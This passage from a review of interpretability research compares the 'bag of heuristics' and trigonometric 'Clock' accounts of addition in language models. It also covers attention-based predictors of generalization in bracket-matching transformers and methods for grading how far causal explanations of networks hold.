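- Nested: these networks scored high but seldom perfectly. In the whole population, 28 networks reached 90% and only three reached 100%.
- First-Symbol: 12 one-layer networks answered "true" whenever the string began with an opening bracket. They scored about 55%, because about 55% of the test strings begin with a closing one.

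The First-Symbol networks do not use this heuristic on familiar strings, where it would mislabel half of the false ones. Li and colleagues take the clusters as evidence that networks either follow a rule or don't. This interpretation fits the one-layer networks well, but the three-layer networks' scores are widely spread.

### Reading the rule from attention

To predict the rule, Li and colleagues looked at how much attention each head gives to each bracket when the network reaches the end of the string. A head tracks depth on a string if some cut-off separates the brackets with negative depth from all the others. If it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of bracket, they call it a hierarchical head. Almost all of these heads belong to one of two types:

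- A violation-detecting head gives more attention to brackets with negative depth, which are the places where a string breaks the Nested rule.
- A sign-matching head favours brackets with negative depth if the string ends at a negative depth, and the other brackets if it does not.

On "())", both types of head favour the third bracket. On "())(", which ends at depth 0, the violation-detecting head still favours the third bracket, but the sign-matching head favours the other three.

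A network can classify every training string correctly by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a head that tracks depth through the string suggests that the network has learned something about nesting. Among the networks with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 96% belong to the Nested cluster, and 68% of the networks in that cluster have such a head. The other networks in that cluster show that Nested behaviour can also arise with almost uniform attention. A head that attends equally to all brackets so far can average +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. This average has the same sign as the depth, and a later layer can check whether it was ever negative. This takes at least two layers, which fits the finding that no one-layer network learned Nested.

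Li and colleagues also tested predictions on networks that they had not used for fitting. The scores are AUC-ROC values for ranking Nested networks above the others:

| Predictor | Other networks from the same mix of settings | Networks from a setting left out of the fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

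The training settings alone predict best in the first column, partly because a one-layer network never learns Nested. When the setting is new, they predict barely better than chance, while both attention predictors keep some of their predictive value. The simple statistics, such as the largest attention weight, do not measure depth, yet they predict as well as the hierarchical head. However, the predictor that uses them has to be trained on many networks whose behaviour on new strings is already known. The hierarchical head gives a reason to expect Nested, so in principle a researcher could make the forecast from one network.

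### Removing the attention patterns

The ablation made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Li and colleagues ablated all heads together because some networks have several hierarchical heads and others have none. In networks with violation-detecting heads, accuracy on the new strings fell, so the pattern supports the Nested rule. In networks with sign-matching heads, accuracy rose, so the pattern interfered with the rule it predicts. Ablating one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions, as did replacing each head's attention with its average.

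The task may explain the rise. Every test string ends at depth 0, so a sign-matching head directs attention away from exactly the brackets that break the Nested rule. Equal attention gives those brackets some weight again.

The surprising opposite effects of ablation appear when Li and colleagues classify heads by their behaviour on the new strings. The two types of head identified this way accompany Nested about equally often. When heads are instead classified by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they were for the forecasts, ablation tends to lower accuracy for both types. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings become violation detectors on new ones. The features behind the forecasts were therefore, on average, ones that the networks did use.

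In a second, clearer case, Li and colleagues examined 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the hierarchical rule moves the main auxiliary and produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary produces a question starting with "Doesn't". Both rules fit the training sentences, where the main auxiliary always comes first. In 59 of the models, an attention head in the first three layers attends to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences, and the presence of such a head predicts that a model follows the hierarchical rule with an AUC-ROC of 0.76. (A head that tracks the first auxiliary would attend to the same word on those sentences, which may limit how well these heads predict the rule.) Ablating these heads changed the average probability of the main auxiliary on new sentences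 by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect.

### Four possible explanations

A structure that predicts a rule without supporting it could be left over from an earlier stage of training. First-Symbol looks like an example, because many one-layer networks seem to pass through a stage in which they apply it to new strings, and only networks trained without weight decay still do so at the end of training. Li and colleagues reject this explanation for sign-matching heads because these heads are more common with weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded structure. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since weight decay also affects which rule a network learns. The heads may be more common partly because the rule they predict is more common.

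The head and the rule could instead have a common cause. Li and colleagues conjecture that sign-matching heads are "spandrels", by-products of learning Nested. For example, a network might classify strings using a representation of depth that also shapes attention patterns the classification does not need. The training settings cannot be the whole common cause, because in every setting that produced scores both above and below 50%, the median network without a hierarchical head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of those with one. But the study does not test whether a shared representation of depth is responsible. Li and colleagues also suggest that the heads may simply malfunction on new strings. That fits the way sign-matching heads direct attention away from violations, although the ablations give little evidence that the networks needed these heads much on familiar strings.

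Backup circuits are the third candidate explanation. Flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average, and the effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues propose that redundant circuits make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. They did not identify such a circuit, and because they flattened all heads at once, a backup would have to work with uniform attention. Redundancy also cannot explain why removing a pattern strengthens the Nested rule, since a backup would at best restore the original behaviour.

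Finally, the ablation may have missed a real dependence, and the evidence supports this explanation for violation-detecting heads. A researcher who ablated them only on familiar strings would have concluded that they hardly matter. Li and colleagues therefore treat a negative result on familiar data as weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. In the question task, ablation showed no dependence on new sentences either, but the other heads were still intact and may have compensated.

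The result of an ablation also depends on what the researcher removes. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) could read depth and related information from networks trained on brackets. Deleting the directions that hold this information had comparatively little effect, but blocking attention to the most recent unclosed bracket sharply reduced accuracy over long distances. The deletion experiment alone would have made nesting look unimportant to these networks.

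### Whether prediction counts as understanding

Li and colleagues argue that interpretability should aim to simulate networks as well as control them. They count it as understanding if an interpretation lets us predict what a network will do on inputs nobody has tried, even if the features involved play no causal role. They call this aim instrumentalist, after the view in philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations rather than descriptions of hidden reality. They compare their method to twin studies in genetics, which can be more informative than editing a single gene because the edit may disrupt unrelated processes.

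Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A correlation across many networks can meet all three standards. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) says that researchers can pursue mechanistic understanding with correlational methods, but that these methods will probably be less faithful on average than methods that intervene. Joshi and colleagues are more sceptical of correlational evidence, because a classifier may read a property very accurately from a direction in a model's state even when steering the model along that direction does not reliably change its behaviour.

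Prediction is a good test of understanding, but understanding requires more than prediction. Depth, width and weight decay gave the best predictions for networks from familiar settings, yet someone who knows only these three values knows nothing about how a particular network works. Relying on prediction can also mislead an engineer who wants to stop a network from following Nested. The engineer might remove the sign-matching heads because they predict that behavior, but removing them would strengthen the rule. Someone who only needs to forecast what the unmodified network will do would not have this problem.

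So far, the predictive standard has been hard to meet in large language models. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal states did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

### Whether the correlation survives a change of training

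A correlation found in one population of networks may not hold in networks trained differently. The 270 networks share a training set, a learning rate and a basic design, so a head might appear alongside Nested only because of how networks of this kind learn it. The fall from 0.85 to 0.73 on left-out settings shows some of this weakness, even though those settings come from the same small grid. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time. All of them scored above 60% on the new strings, closer to Nested than to Equal-Count, but an ordinary LSTM has no attention heads that could have predicted this.

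The main reply is that the head still predicts better than chance in left-out settings, where the hyperparameters do not, and that the approach also worked on the question task. But the question task needed a different feature, so that result is evidence for the approach and not for the bracket heads. Li and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and warn that the patterns may matter less in larger models.

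Two studies from 2026 tested more varied populations of networks, using predictors based on circuits instead of attention patterns. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues tested 13 language models from six families in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026). The median model solved 87.4% of sums written in digits, but 36.4% in English words and 6.8% in Italian words. For each model, they found the 1% of MLP units that mattered most for sums in digits and measured how much these overlapped with the top 1% for sums in words. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the correlation for Italian (0.47) was not statistically significant.

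De Varda and colleagues patched the units and confirmed that the predictor does have a causal role here. It predicts failure better than success. Models almost always fail on a sum written in words when they don't engage the circuit for digits, but engaging it does not guarantee a right answer. The relation disappears if the researchers use sums in digits that the model cannot solve to locate the circuit. De Varda and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why the relation holds or when it should break.

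Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 image classifiers, spanning four architectures and four training objectives, by a score based on their circuits. The score is high when a network uses similar circuits for the same class across image styles and different circuits for different classes. On one benchmark, the score's rank correlation with accuracy on new styles was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures that compare internal states rather than circuits.

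Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, with enough sampled styles, the score recovers the true ranking of the networks. The proof assumes that a network with higher accuracy on new styles always has a higher true score, which is the relation that the objection puts in doubt. They check this assumption only on their own pool of networks, so someone would have to check it again for networks trained in another way.

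## Two accounts of addition in the same language models

Two groups that study the same models with different methods can also reach opposite conclusions. In October 2024, Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models add with a bag of heuristics. Four months later, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) concluded that the models use a general method, the Clock algorithm, which turns numbers into angles and adds the angles.

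### The models and the sums

GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both studies. The table shows each model's accuracy on addition:

| Model | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 23% | 80.5% (main model) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 77.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 97% (main model) | Not studied |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | Not studied |
| Llama3.1-8B | Not studied | 98.0% |

The two figures for GPT-J describe the same network. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers from 0 to 300 and prompts that contain only the addition problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers from 0 to 99 and added an instruction to output only a number. This instruction improved accuracy considerably.

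Both groups ran their patching experiments on sums that the model gets right, but for GPT-J the two sets of sums are largely different. Pairs of numbers below 100 are about 11% of those in the first study. Even if GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, as it did in the second study, they would make up only about two fifths of its right answers in the first.

### Neurons that respond to patterns in numbers

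To find the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on a different sum. They measured how much this lowered the probability of the original answer and raised that of the other sum's answer. In Llama3-8B, a few heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. Six heads and the MLPs are enough for addition.

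Patching single neurons then showed that few of them matter. Keeping the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of a layer, was enough for high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when these neurons are active and sorted the patterns into types:

- Ranges: the result lies between 240 and 270, or the first number is below 50.
- Remainders: a number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.
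- Digit patterns: the tens digit of the result is 6.
- Identical numbers: both numbers in the sum are the same.

A fifth type occurs only in division. To match a neuron to a rule, a program lists the prompts that fit the rule, then lists the same number of prompts on which the neuron contributes most. The neuron matches if the two lists share at least 60% of their prompts. 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule. The researchers defined the types after looking at the neurons, so the high share partly reflects their choice of categories.

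They tested the heuristics with two ablations. In the first, they set all the neurons of one heuristic to zero. Accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and it generally fell less on other prompts. Each prompt fits several heuristics, so the remaining ones still support the right answer. In the second, they removed neurons from all the heuristics that apply to a given prompt, which reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that do not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the heuristics that apply brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they checked.

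The model's mistakes do not come from missing rules. In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the prompts the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support.

These ablations are good evidence that the neurons are necessary and that each matters mainly for certain prompts. They are weaker evidence against a general algorithm, because its parts could also respond to patterns in the numbers.

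### Adding numbers as angles

The Clock algorithm places each number on a circle. With a period of 10, each step of one is a turn of 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. Adding the angles gives 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15.

A network would probably store the sine and cosine of each angle rather than the angle itself. It could then combine them with the angle-addition formulas:

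$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 7 + 8, the cosine is (−0.309)(0.309) − (−0.951)(−0.951) = −1, and the sine is (−0.951)(0.309) + (−0.309)(−0.951) = 0. The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, as expected.

The network still has to turn this point into an answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around like a clock) does this. Starting from the angle of the sum, it winds the clock back by each possible answer $c$. The score is highest when this leads back to zero. On the circle with period 10, the score is

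$$\cos\big(36^\circ\times(15-c)\big)$$

This gives 1 for 5, 15 and 25, and 0.81 for 14 and 16, so the circle identifies only the last digit. On a second circle with period 100, 15 again scores 1, while 5 and 25 score 0.81 and 14 and 16 score 0.998. The short period separates neighbouring numbers and the long one separates distant numbers, so together they single out 15 among the numbers below 100. But 115 has the same angles as 15 on both circles, so the network needs something else to distinguish them.

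### Fitting the helix and patching it in

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with GPT-J's internal states for the numbers 0 to 360. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10, and a straight-line term, because the main direction of variation among numbers below 100 is nearly linear. Their model of the state for a number $a$ is

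$$h(a)=C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\big]^{\top}$$

where the matrix $C$ comes from linear regression. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, and this one combines four circles with one line.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran a sum with a wrong first number and replaced the state of that number with the fitted state for the right one. They then measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The table gives the average over 100 pairs of sums, at the best layer for each kind of replacement:

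| What replaces the state | Rise in score | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| The real state for the right number | 8.34 | 100% |
| The helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| The nine main directions of variation | 6.13 | 74% |
| A ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix also worked on numbers left out of the fit, while a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect. Removing the helix from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

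The same kind of fit works for the sum. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for $a+b$ restored the answer better than the 27 main directions of variation at the last position. From further patching, Kantamneni and Tegmark divide GPT-J's addition into four stages:

1. The network represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
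3. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

They also examined single neurons. GPT-J still completed 80% of the sums when they fixed all but about 1% of the neurons at their mean values. They also replaced the inputs to the remaining neurons with fitted functions of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, made of a linear term and waves with the same four periods. Performance was about 75% of what the real inputs gave.

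The third stage has the weakest evidence. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for $a$ and $b$ entering this stage and a helix for $a+b$ leaving it, but they could not isolate the angle-addition formulas that would connect them. They acknowledge that small transformers can also add with a different method, called the Pizza algorithm. A set of neurons that each handle certain combinations of remainders, much like those Nikankin and colleagues describe, might also produce the same helix.

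GPT-J's mistakes do not show which account is correct. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. The Clock explains this well, because an answer off by 10 scores perfectly on the three short circles and only slightly lower on the long one. But a bag of heuristics would make the same mistakes if its rules for the last digit were reliable and its rules for the range were weak.

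### The two accounts side by side

| | Bag of heuristics | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Single neurons | Subspaces of the internal state, then neurons |
| Main test | Remove neurons and see which prompts fail | Replace a state with a fitted helix and see whether the answer returns |
| Numbers tested | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Operations | Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division | Addition, with brief tests of other tasks |
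| Left unexplained | 9% of the important neurons, and whether a common procedure connects the rest | About 14% of the first number's effect, about a quarter of performance with fitted neurons, and the step that combines the numbers |

The shares in the last row measure different things, so a smaller share does not show that an account is more complete. The main tests also do not contradict each other, because a network could pass both if its neurons follow narrow rules that together move a point around a circle.

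### Heuristic neurons as parts of a Clock

Several kinds of heuristic are periodic by definition. A rule about remainders after division by 5 repeats every five numbers, a rule about the last digit repeats every ten, and a rule about the tens digit repeats every hundred. Nikankin and colleagues list one neuron in Llama3-8B as a digit-pattern heuristic for addition. It most strongly favours numbers such as 63, 163, 263, 363, 663 and 963, so its pattern continues well beyond 600, the largest sum in their experiments.

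*Arithmetic in the Wild* gives the most detailed evidence that such neurons work together. The researchers studied Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which Kantamneni and Tegmark's results were weakest. They used DAS to find the subspace that holds the sum after layer 18, then picked out the 28 neurons in that layer's MLP, about 0.2% of the total, that write most directly to that subspace.

Each of these neurons is active at regular intervals as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to directions in the state that have the same period. Setting all 28 to zero lowered addition accuracy from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that MLP, while keeping the rest of the network intact, left accuracy at 86%.

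Within each period, every active neuron contributes a vector in a two-dimensional plane, and the sum of these vectors points to the angle for the correct answer. For "four hours after 18:00", that is the angle for 22. A single neuron looks like a heuristic about remainders, but together the neurons represent the remainder of the sum. Removing the two neurons with period 2 moves probability from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity, which is the effect that removing a short period should have if the model uses the Clock.

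The model also uses these neurons for months, weekdays and hours. Given "six months after August", it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers transplanted the relevant part of the state into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Even when the transplant came from a question about months that the model gets wrong, the answer was the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and failed only at the conversion.

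The transplants also raised the probability of 114. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle, and a periodic code would not distinguish them. Rules about the last two digits would not distinguish them either, but rules about ranges would.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose another way to combine the findings, arguing that heuristic neurons belong to separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. Working with three-digit numbers, they selected neurons whose activity distinguishes sums of digits at one position, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They then swapped those neurons' activity between prompts. Putting the units circuit's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573.

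In Llama 3 8B, the swap changed the answer as predicted in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds, where each figure comes from the best of several selection thresholds. The method is coarse because the digit circuits contain, on average, about 60% of a layer's MLP neurons. In a small set of plots, rules about even results appeared in the units circuit, and a rule for results from 900 to 999 appeared in the hundreds circuit. Baeumel and colleagues call this comparison preliminary.

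### Findings that resist the combination

Some heuristics do not fit the circles. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to remainders after division by numbers such as 3, 7 and 11, which are not periods of the helix. They also list a rule for identical numbers, which does not describe a position on a circle. But their list covers all four arithmetic operations, so it is unclear how much these neurons matter for addition.

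Range heuristics are harder to explain with the helix. Over numbers from 0 to 300, a neuron with period 100 should be active about three times, but a range neuron is active over one continuous stretch. The line in the helix could explain neurons that respond to all small numbers, but a neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 would need a more complicated mixture of the line and the circles.

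Llama models fit the Clock less well than GPT-J does. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for $a+b$ had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B. They think the model probably uses a modified algorithm, possibly because of its gated MLPs, which multiply two signals inside each neuron. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found periodic neurons in the same model, but the researchers had to make the signal ten times its normal strength to control the model's answers through the periodic directions, and the intervention still failed on some prompts. The 28 neurons also do worse when both numbers are large, perhaps because the selection missed neurons with longer periods.

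The proposals for combining the accounts also differ. Digit circuits need a separate mechanism for carrying, while a circle with period 100 adds the last two digits at once, so a carry from units to tens needs no extra step. To test whether the units circuit includes the carry, Baeumel and colleagues took that circuit from 347 + 415 = 762 and put it into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should become 582 if the circuit includes the carry and 572 if it does not. Across 200 such pairs, the answer without the carry gained much more probability.

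If the model used a Clock and only its short circles had changed, the answer in this example should instead have been 582. The long circle would still point to 78, and the nearest number ending in 2 is 82. The result therefore fits separate digit circuits somewhat better, although the neurons in the units circuit may not be the same as those for the short periods.

The important neurons also differ between operations. In the first study, those for two operations overlap by only 54% on average. In the digit circuits of Llama 3 8B, the top neurons for addition and subtraction overlap by less than 20%. Subtraction on a clock means turning the other way, so a single general mechanism could presumably reuse more of its neurons. The low overlap is evidence against one shared arithmetic procedure, but it does not rule out a Clock that works only for addition.

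### Why small numbers cannot decide

A wave with period 100 completes only one cycle between 0 and 99, so it can look like a range heuristic. Suppose a neuron is active for numbers from 0 to 49 and inactive from 50 to 99. The best-fitting wave with period 100 accounts for 81% of its variation. If we extend the numbers to 299 and the neuron stays inactive above 49, that share falls to 16%. If the neuron instead becomes active again from 100 to 149 and from 200 to 249, the share stays at 81%.

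Any pattern over the numbers 0 to 99 can be written exactly as a sum of waves whose periods are 100 divided by a whole number. Finding waves is therefore unsurprising, but finding that only four periods account for most of the pattern is informative. Because there are only 10,000 possible addition problems, a large collection of narrow rules could also cover them all.

Testing GPT-J above 99 creates a different problem because the model's main direction of variation breaks sharply at 100, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently. If the helix for small numbers fails there, that could mean the model uses a new helix or none. Llama is a better subject because it treats every number up to 999 as a single token (the unit of text a model reads or writes at once) and still adds well in this range.

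*Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that when the sum is a single token, several strategies work, and the representations the model learns depend on the training procedure. When the answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, and it learns circular representations. This explains how longer numbers can make a Clock more likely, but it does not show which method an existing language model uses for short ones.

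### An experiment that could decide

A fair test would compare both accounts on the same neurons, prompts and numbers. One version for a Llama model could work like this:

1. Use numbers from 0 to 499, so that every sum is still a single token.
2. For each important neuron, find the best set of waves and the best heuristic rule, using only numbers below 200.
3. Predict the neuron's activity on larger numbers from each description.
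4. Replace its real activity with each prediction and measure how often the model still answers correctly.

If the same neurons still compute the sums and their activations still follow their waves, the Clock is the better account. If other neurons compute them, each over its own range of numbers, the bag of heuristics is better. The model has certainly seen many of these numbers in training, so the test shows which explanation extends to new sums, not whether the model could add numbers unlike any it has seen.

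*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) applies another useful check to models trained on modular arithmetic. The researchers recorded a layer's activity for every pair of numbers, arranged it in a grid and used a two-dimensional Fourier transform to separate out the patterns that depend on the sum. A small set of these patterns was both sufficient and necessary for the models' performance. The same experiment on a language model would show whether the non-periodic activity left over from the Clock contributes much to its performance.

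The predictions also differ when the circles conflict. Suppose the original answer is 571 and an intervention changes only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so that they point to a last digit of 9. The long circle still points to 71, so the Clock would give 569, the nearest number ending in 9. Rules for separate digits would keep the 7 in the tens place and give 579.

Baeumel and colleagues' results are consistent with both outcomes. When they swapped the units circuit in Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability. Of these, 49 went to other combinations of digits from the two original answers. The other 30 went to answers they didn't track, which would include numbers like 569. An easy first test would be to sort those answers by their distance from the original sum. If testing favors neither description, both may fit the model equally well, as the two algorithms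 for And-Or did.

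## Generality as a matter of degree

A description such as the Clock may fit a language model's addition on most sums and fail on the rest, which leaves it unclear whether the model runs the Clock. Nearly all the tests so far returned percentages rather than a yes or no, and the percentages changed with the inputs.

### Generality profiles

On a graded view, researchers should record those changes instead of looking for one verdict. They choose a family of input distributions and measure the network's accuracy, its IIA for a given high-level model, and its ablation loss on each distribution. Ablation loss here is the drop in accuracy after removing the part of the network that stands for a variable. These measurements form the network's generality profile.

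Suppose three networks have learned to decide whether two strings of letters are identical. Their training strings had up to five letters, all from A to J. The high-level model compares the first halves, stores the result in a variable V, and then compares the second halves. The numbers in this table are invented. Each cell gives accuracy, IIA for V and ablation loss, in that order and in percent or percentage points:

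| Network | Familiar strings | Longer strings | New letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 / 98 / 25 | 95 / 92 / 22 | 60 / 58 / 4 |
| Q | 100 / 98 / 25 | 70 / 66 / 3 | 97 / 95 / 24 |
| R | 99 / 96 / 24 | 65 / 60 / 2 | 58 / 55 / 3 |

One network is at least as general as another over this family if its accuracy and IIA are at least as high on every distribution. P and Q are both more general than R. But P does better than Q on longer strings and worse on new letters, so neither is more general than the other. The ordering is therefore partial, and adding distributions to the family can make more pairs incomparable but never fewer.

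A weighted average would produce a single ranking of P and Q, but the ranking depends on the weights. If 50% of the inputs are familiar, 40% are longer and 10% have new letters, P averages 94% accuracy and Q about 88%. If 10% are longer and 40% have new letters, P averages about 84% and Q about 96%.

Ablation loss isn't part of the ordering because a larger loss is not better in itself. It helps to explain the other figures. P's loss falls from 25 points to 4 on new letters, which suggests that the part standing for V contributes little there. (Compensation by other components could also produce a small loss.)

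Real networks can have ordered profiles too. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave ten language models 214 pairs of school mathematics problems, each pair sharing a structure but differing in story and numbers. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the target problems directly. When they had to write a formula for the first problem of each pair and apply it to the second, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. With an extended range of numbers, their scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. The larger model scored higher on all three measures, but by only 1.4 percentage points on direct solving, the measure a benchmark would normally report.

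### Finding where an explanation works

An average over a single distribution can also hide differences between inputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes IIA as "a graded faithfulness metric". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a high-level model as an η-faithful interpretation of a circuit if it abstracts the circuit and their outputs differ by less than a tolerance η. Every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself by this definition, so a good score means little unless the high-level model is also simpler than the circuit.

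Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an explanation is mostly right or completely misleading when 70% of its swaps succeed. The answer depends on which swaps fail. An earlier paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap counts as total failure.

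*Bucketing the Good Apples* relaxes that requirement. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly. Failures of the explanation then do not get mixed up with failures of the network.
2. Find a candidate alignment map, for example with DAS.
3. Build an interchangeability graph. Each input is a node, and an edge joins two inputs if swaps in both directions have the predicted effect for every variable. Then search for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the possible edges are present. This near-clique is the "target bucket", and the remaining inputs go into another bucket.
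4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. It can use properties that a person has labelled or features from a sparse autoencoder.

A group of $n$ inputs with $E$ edges has density

$$\rho=\frac{2E}{n(n-1)}$$

A group of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so it can be missing up to 99 edges and still have a density of 0.98. Finding the largest such group exactly is impractical on big graphs, so the search builds a separate group from each of the ten inputs with the most edges. At each step it adds the input that leaves the density highest, and it stops before the density falls below 0.98. It then returns the largest group it found.

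In the paper's logic task, for example, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to evaluate "(o1 and o2) or o3", where o1, o2 and o3 are comparisons between words in the prompt and each is true half of the time. The model reached 99.7% accuracy. The researchers began with a high-level model whose only variable is the final answer. They used DAS to find a subspace for this variable at one position in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

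In the graph, the inputs separated according to whether "o1 and o2" was true. Swaps within each group nearly always worked, and swaps between the groups often failed. The subspace apparently holds o3 and not the final answer. We can check this with a short calculation. If o3 is true in the source, the output after the swap is true, as predicted. If o3 is false in the source, the network outputs the base's value of "o1 and o2", while the high-level model predicts the source's value. That condition is true for a quarter of inputs, so the two values agree with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 5/8. The expected IIA is

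$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times\tfrac58\approx 0.81$$

which is close to the measured 0.78. An explanation that names the wrong variable can therefore get about four fifths of its predictions right.

The cases where "o1 and o2" is false are better evidence than the cases where it is true. When it is false, the answer is the same as o3, so a successful swap transfers the answer. When it is true, the answer is always true, so even a swap that did nothing would score 100%.

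The researchers then added "o1 and o2" to the high-level model and repeated the procedure. DAS located this variable almost perfectly at another position in layer 7. A weaker match in layer 5 split in the same way and led them to o1. Starting from the output alone, they had recovered the whole formula. They conclude that the model computes it in this form rather than as the equivalent "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)". As with And-Or and And-Or-And, this conclusion depends on allowing only linear maps.

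### Two harder cases

In the entity-binding experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The proposed variable was the position of the relevant statement. The graph contained only 24% of the possible edges. The target bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and questions about the middle six fell into the other bucket.

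A classifier given only the position selected new inputs on which the IIA was 90%. The IIA was 98% on inputs selected by a classifier that used sparse-autoencoder features, so the boundary probably depends on more than position. The new inputs came from the same distribution as the old ones, so the result does not show whether the boundary would stay in place with, say, twenty statements.

Gemma answered more than 98% of the questions correctly, including those about the middle statements. It must find those answers some other way, or at least with the help of another variable. The buckets therefore measure how general the explanation is, not how general the network is, and the network may be more general than any single explanation of it.

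The factual-recall experiment tested whether Llama-3.1-8B represents a city's language separately from its country, continent and time zone. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trained for this purpose had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only 14.3% on held-out pairs. Yet the graph contained two dense groups, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. A classifier predicted which group new cities belonged to with 90% accuracy.

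The 98% score is limited evidence, because when the base and the source are both English-speaking cities, the language should stay the same and a swap with no effect passes. The researchers conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. A bucket's score needs to include enough swaps that should change the answer, as it does in the entity-binding task, where the target bucket covers four positions.

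### Combining partial explanations

Pîslar and colleagues combine several partly correct explanations to try to improve on any single one. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, DAS could find each number separately, and at layer 11 it could find only the total. In the layers between, hypotheses such as "the network has already added X and Y" had intermediate scores. The network seems to move gradually from representing the separate numbers to representing their total, and at different layers for different inputs.

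A combined causal model assigns each input to one of several high-level models. For example, it might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is from 4 to 6, and add all three at once when X is larger. The last of these is a trivial model, because it has no intermediate step to test. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combined model as

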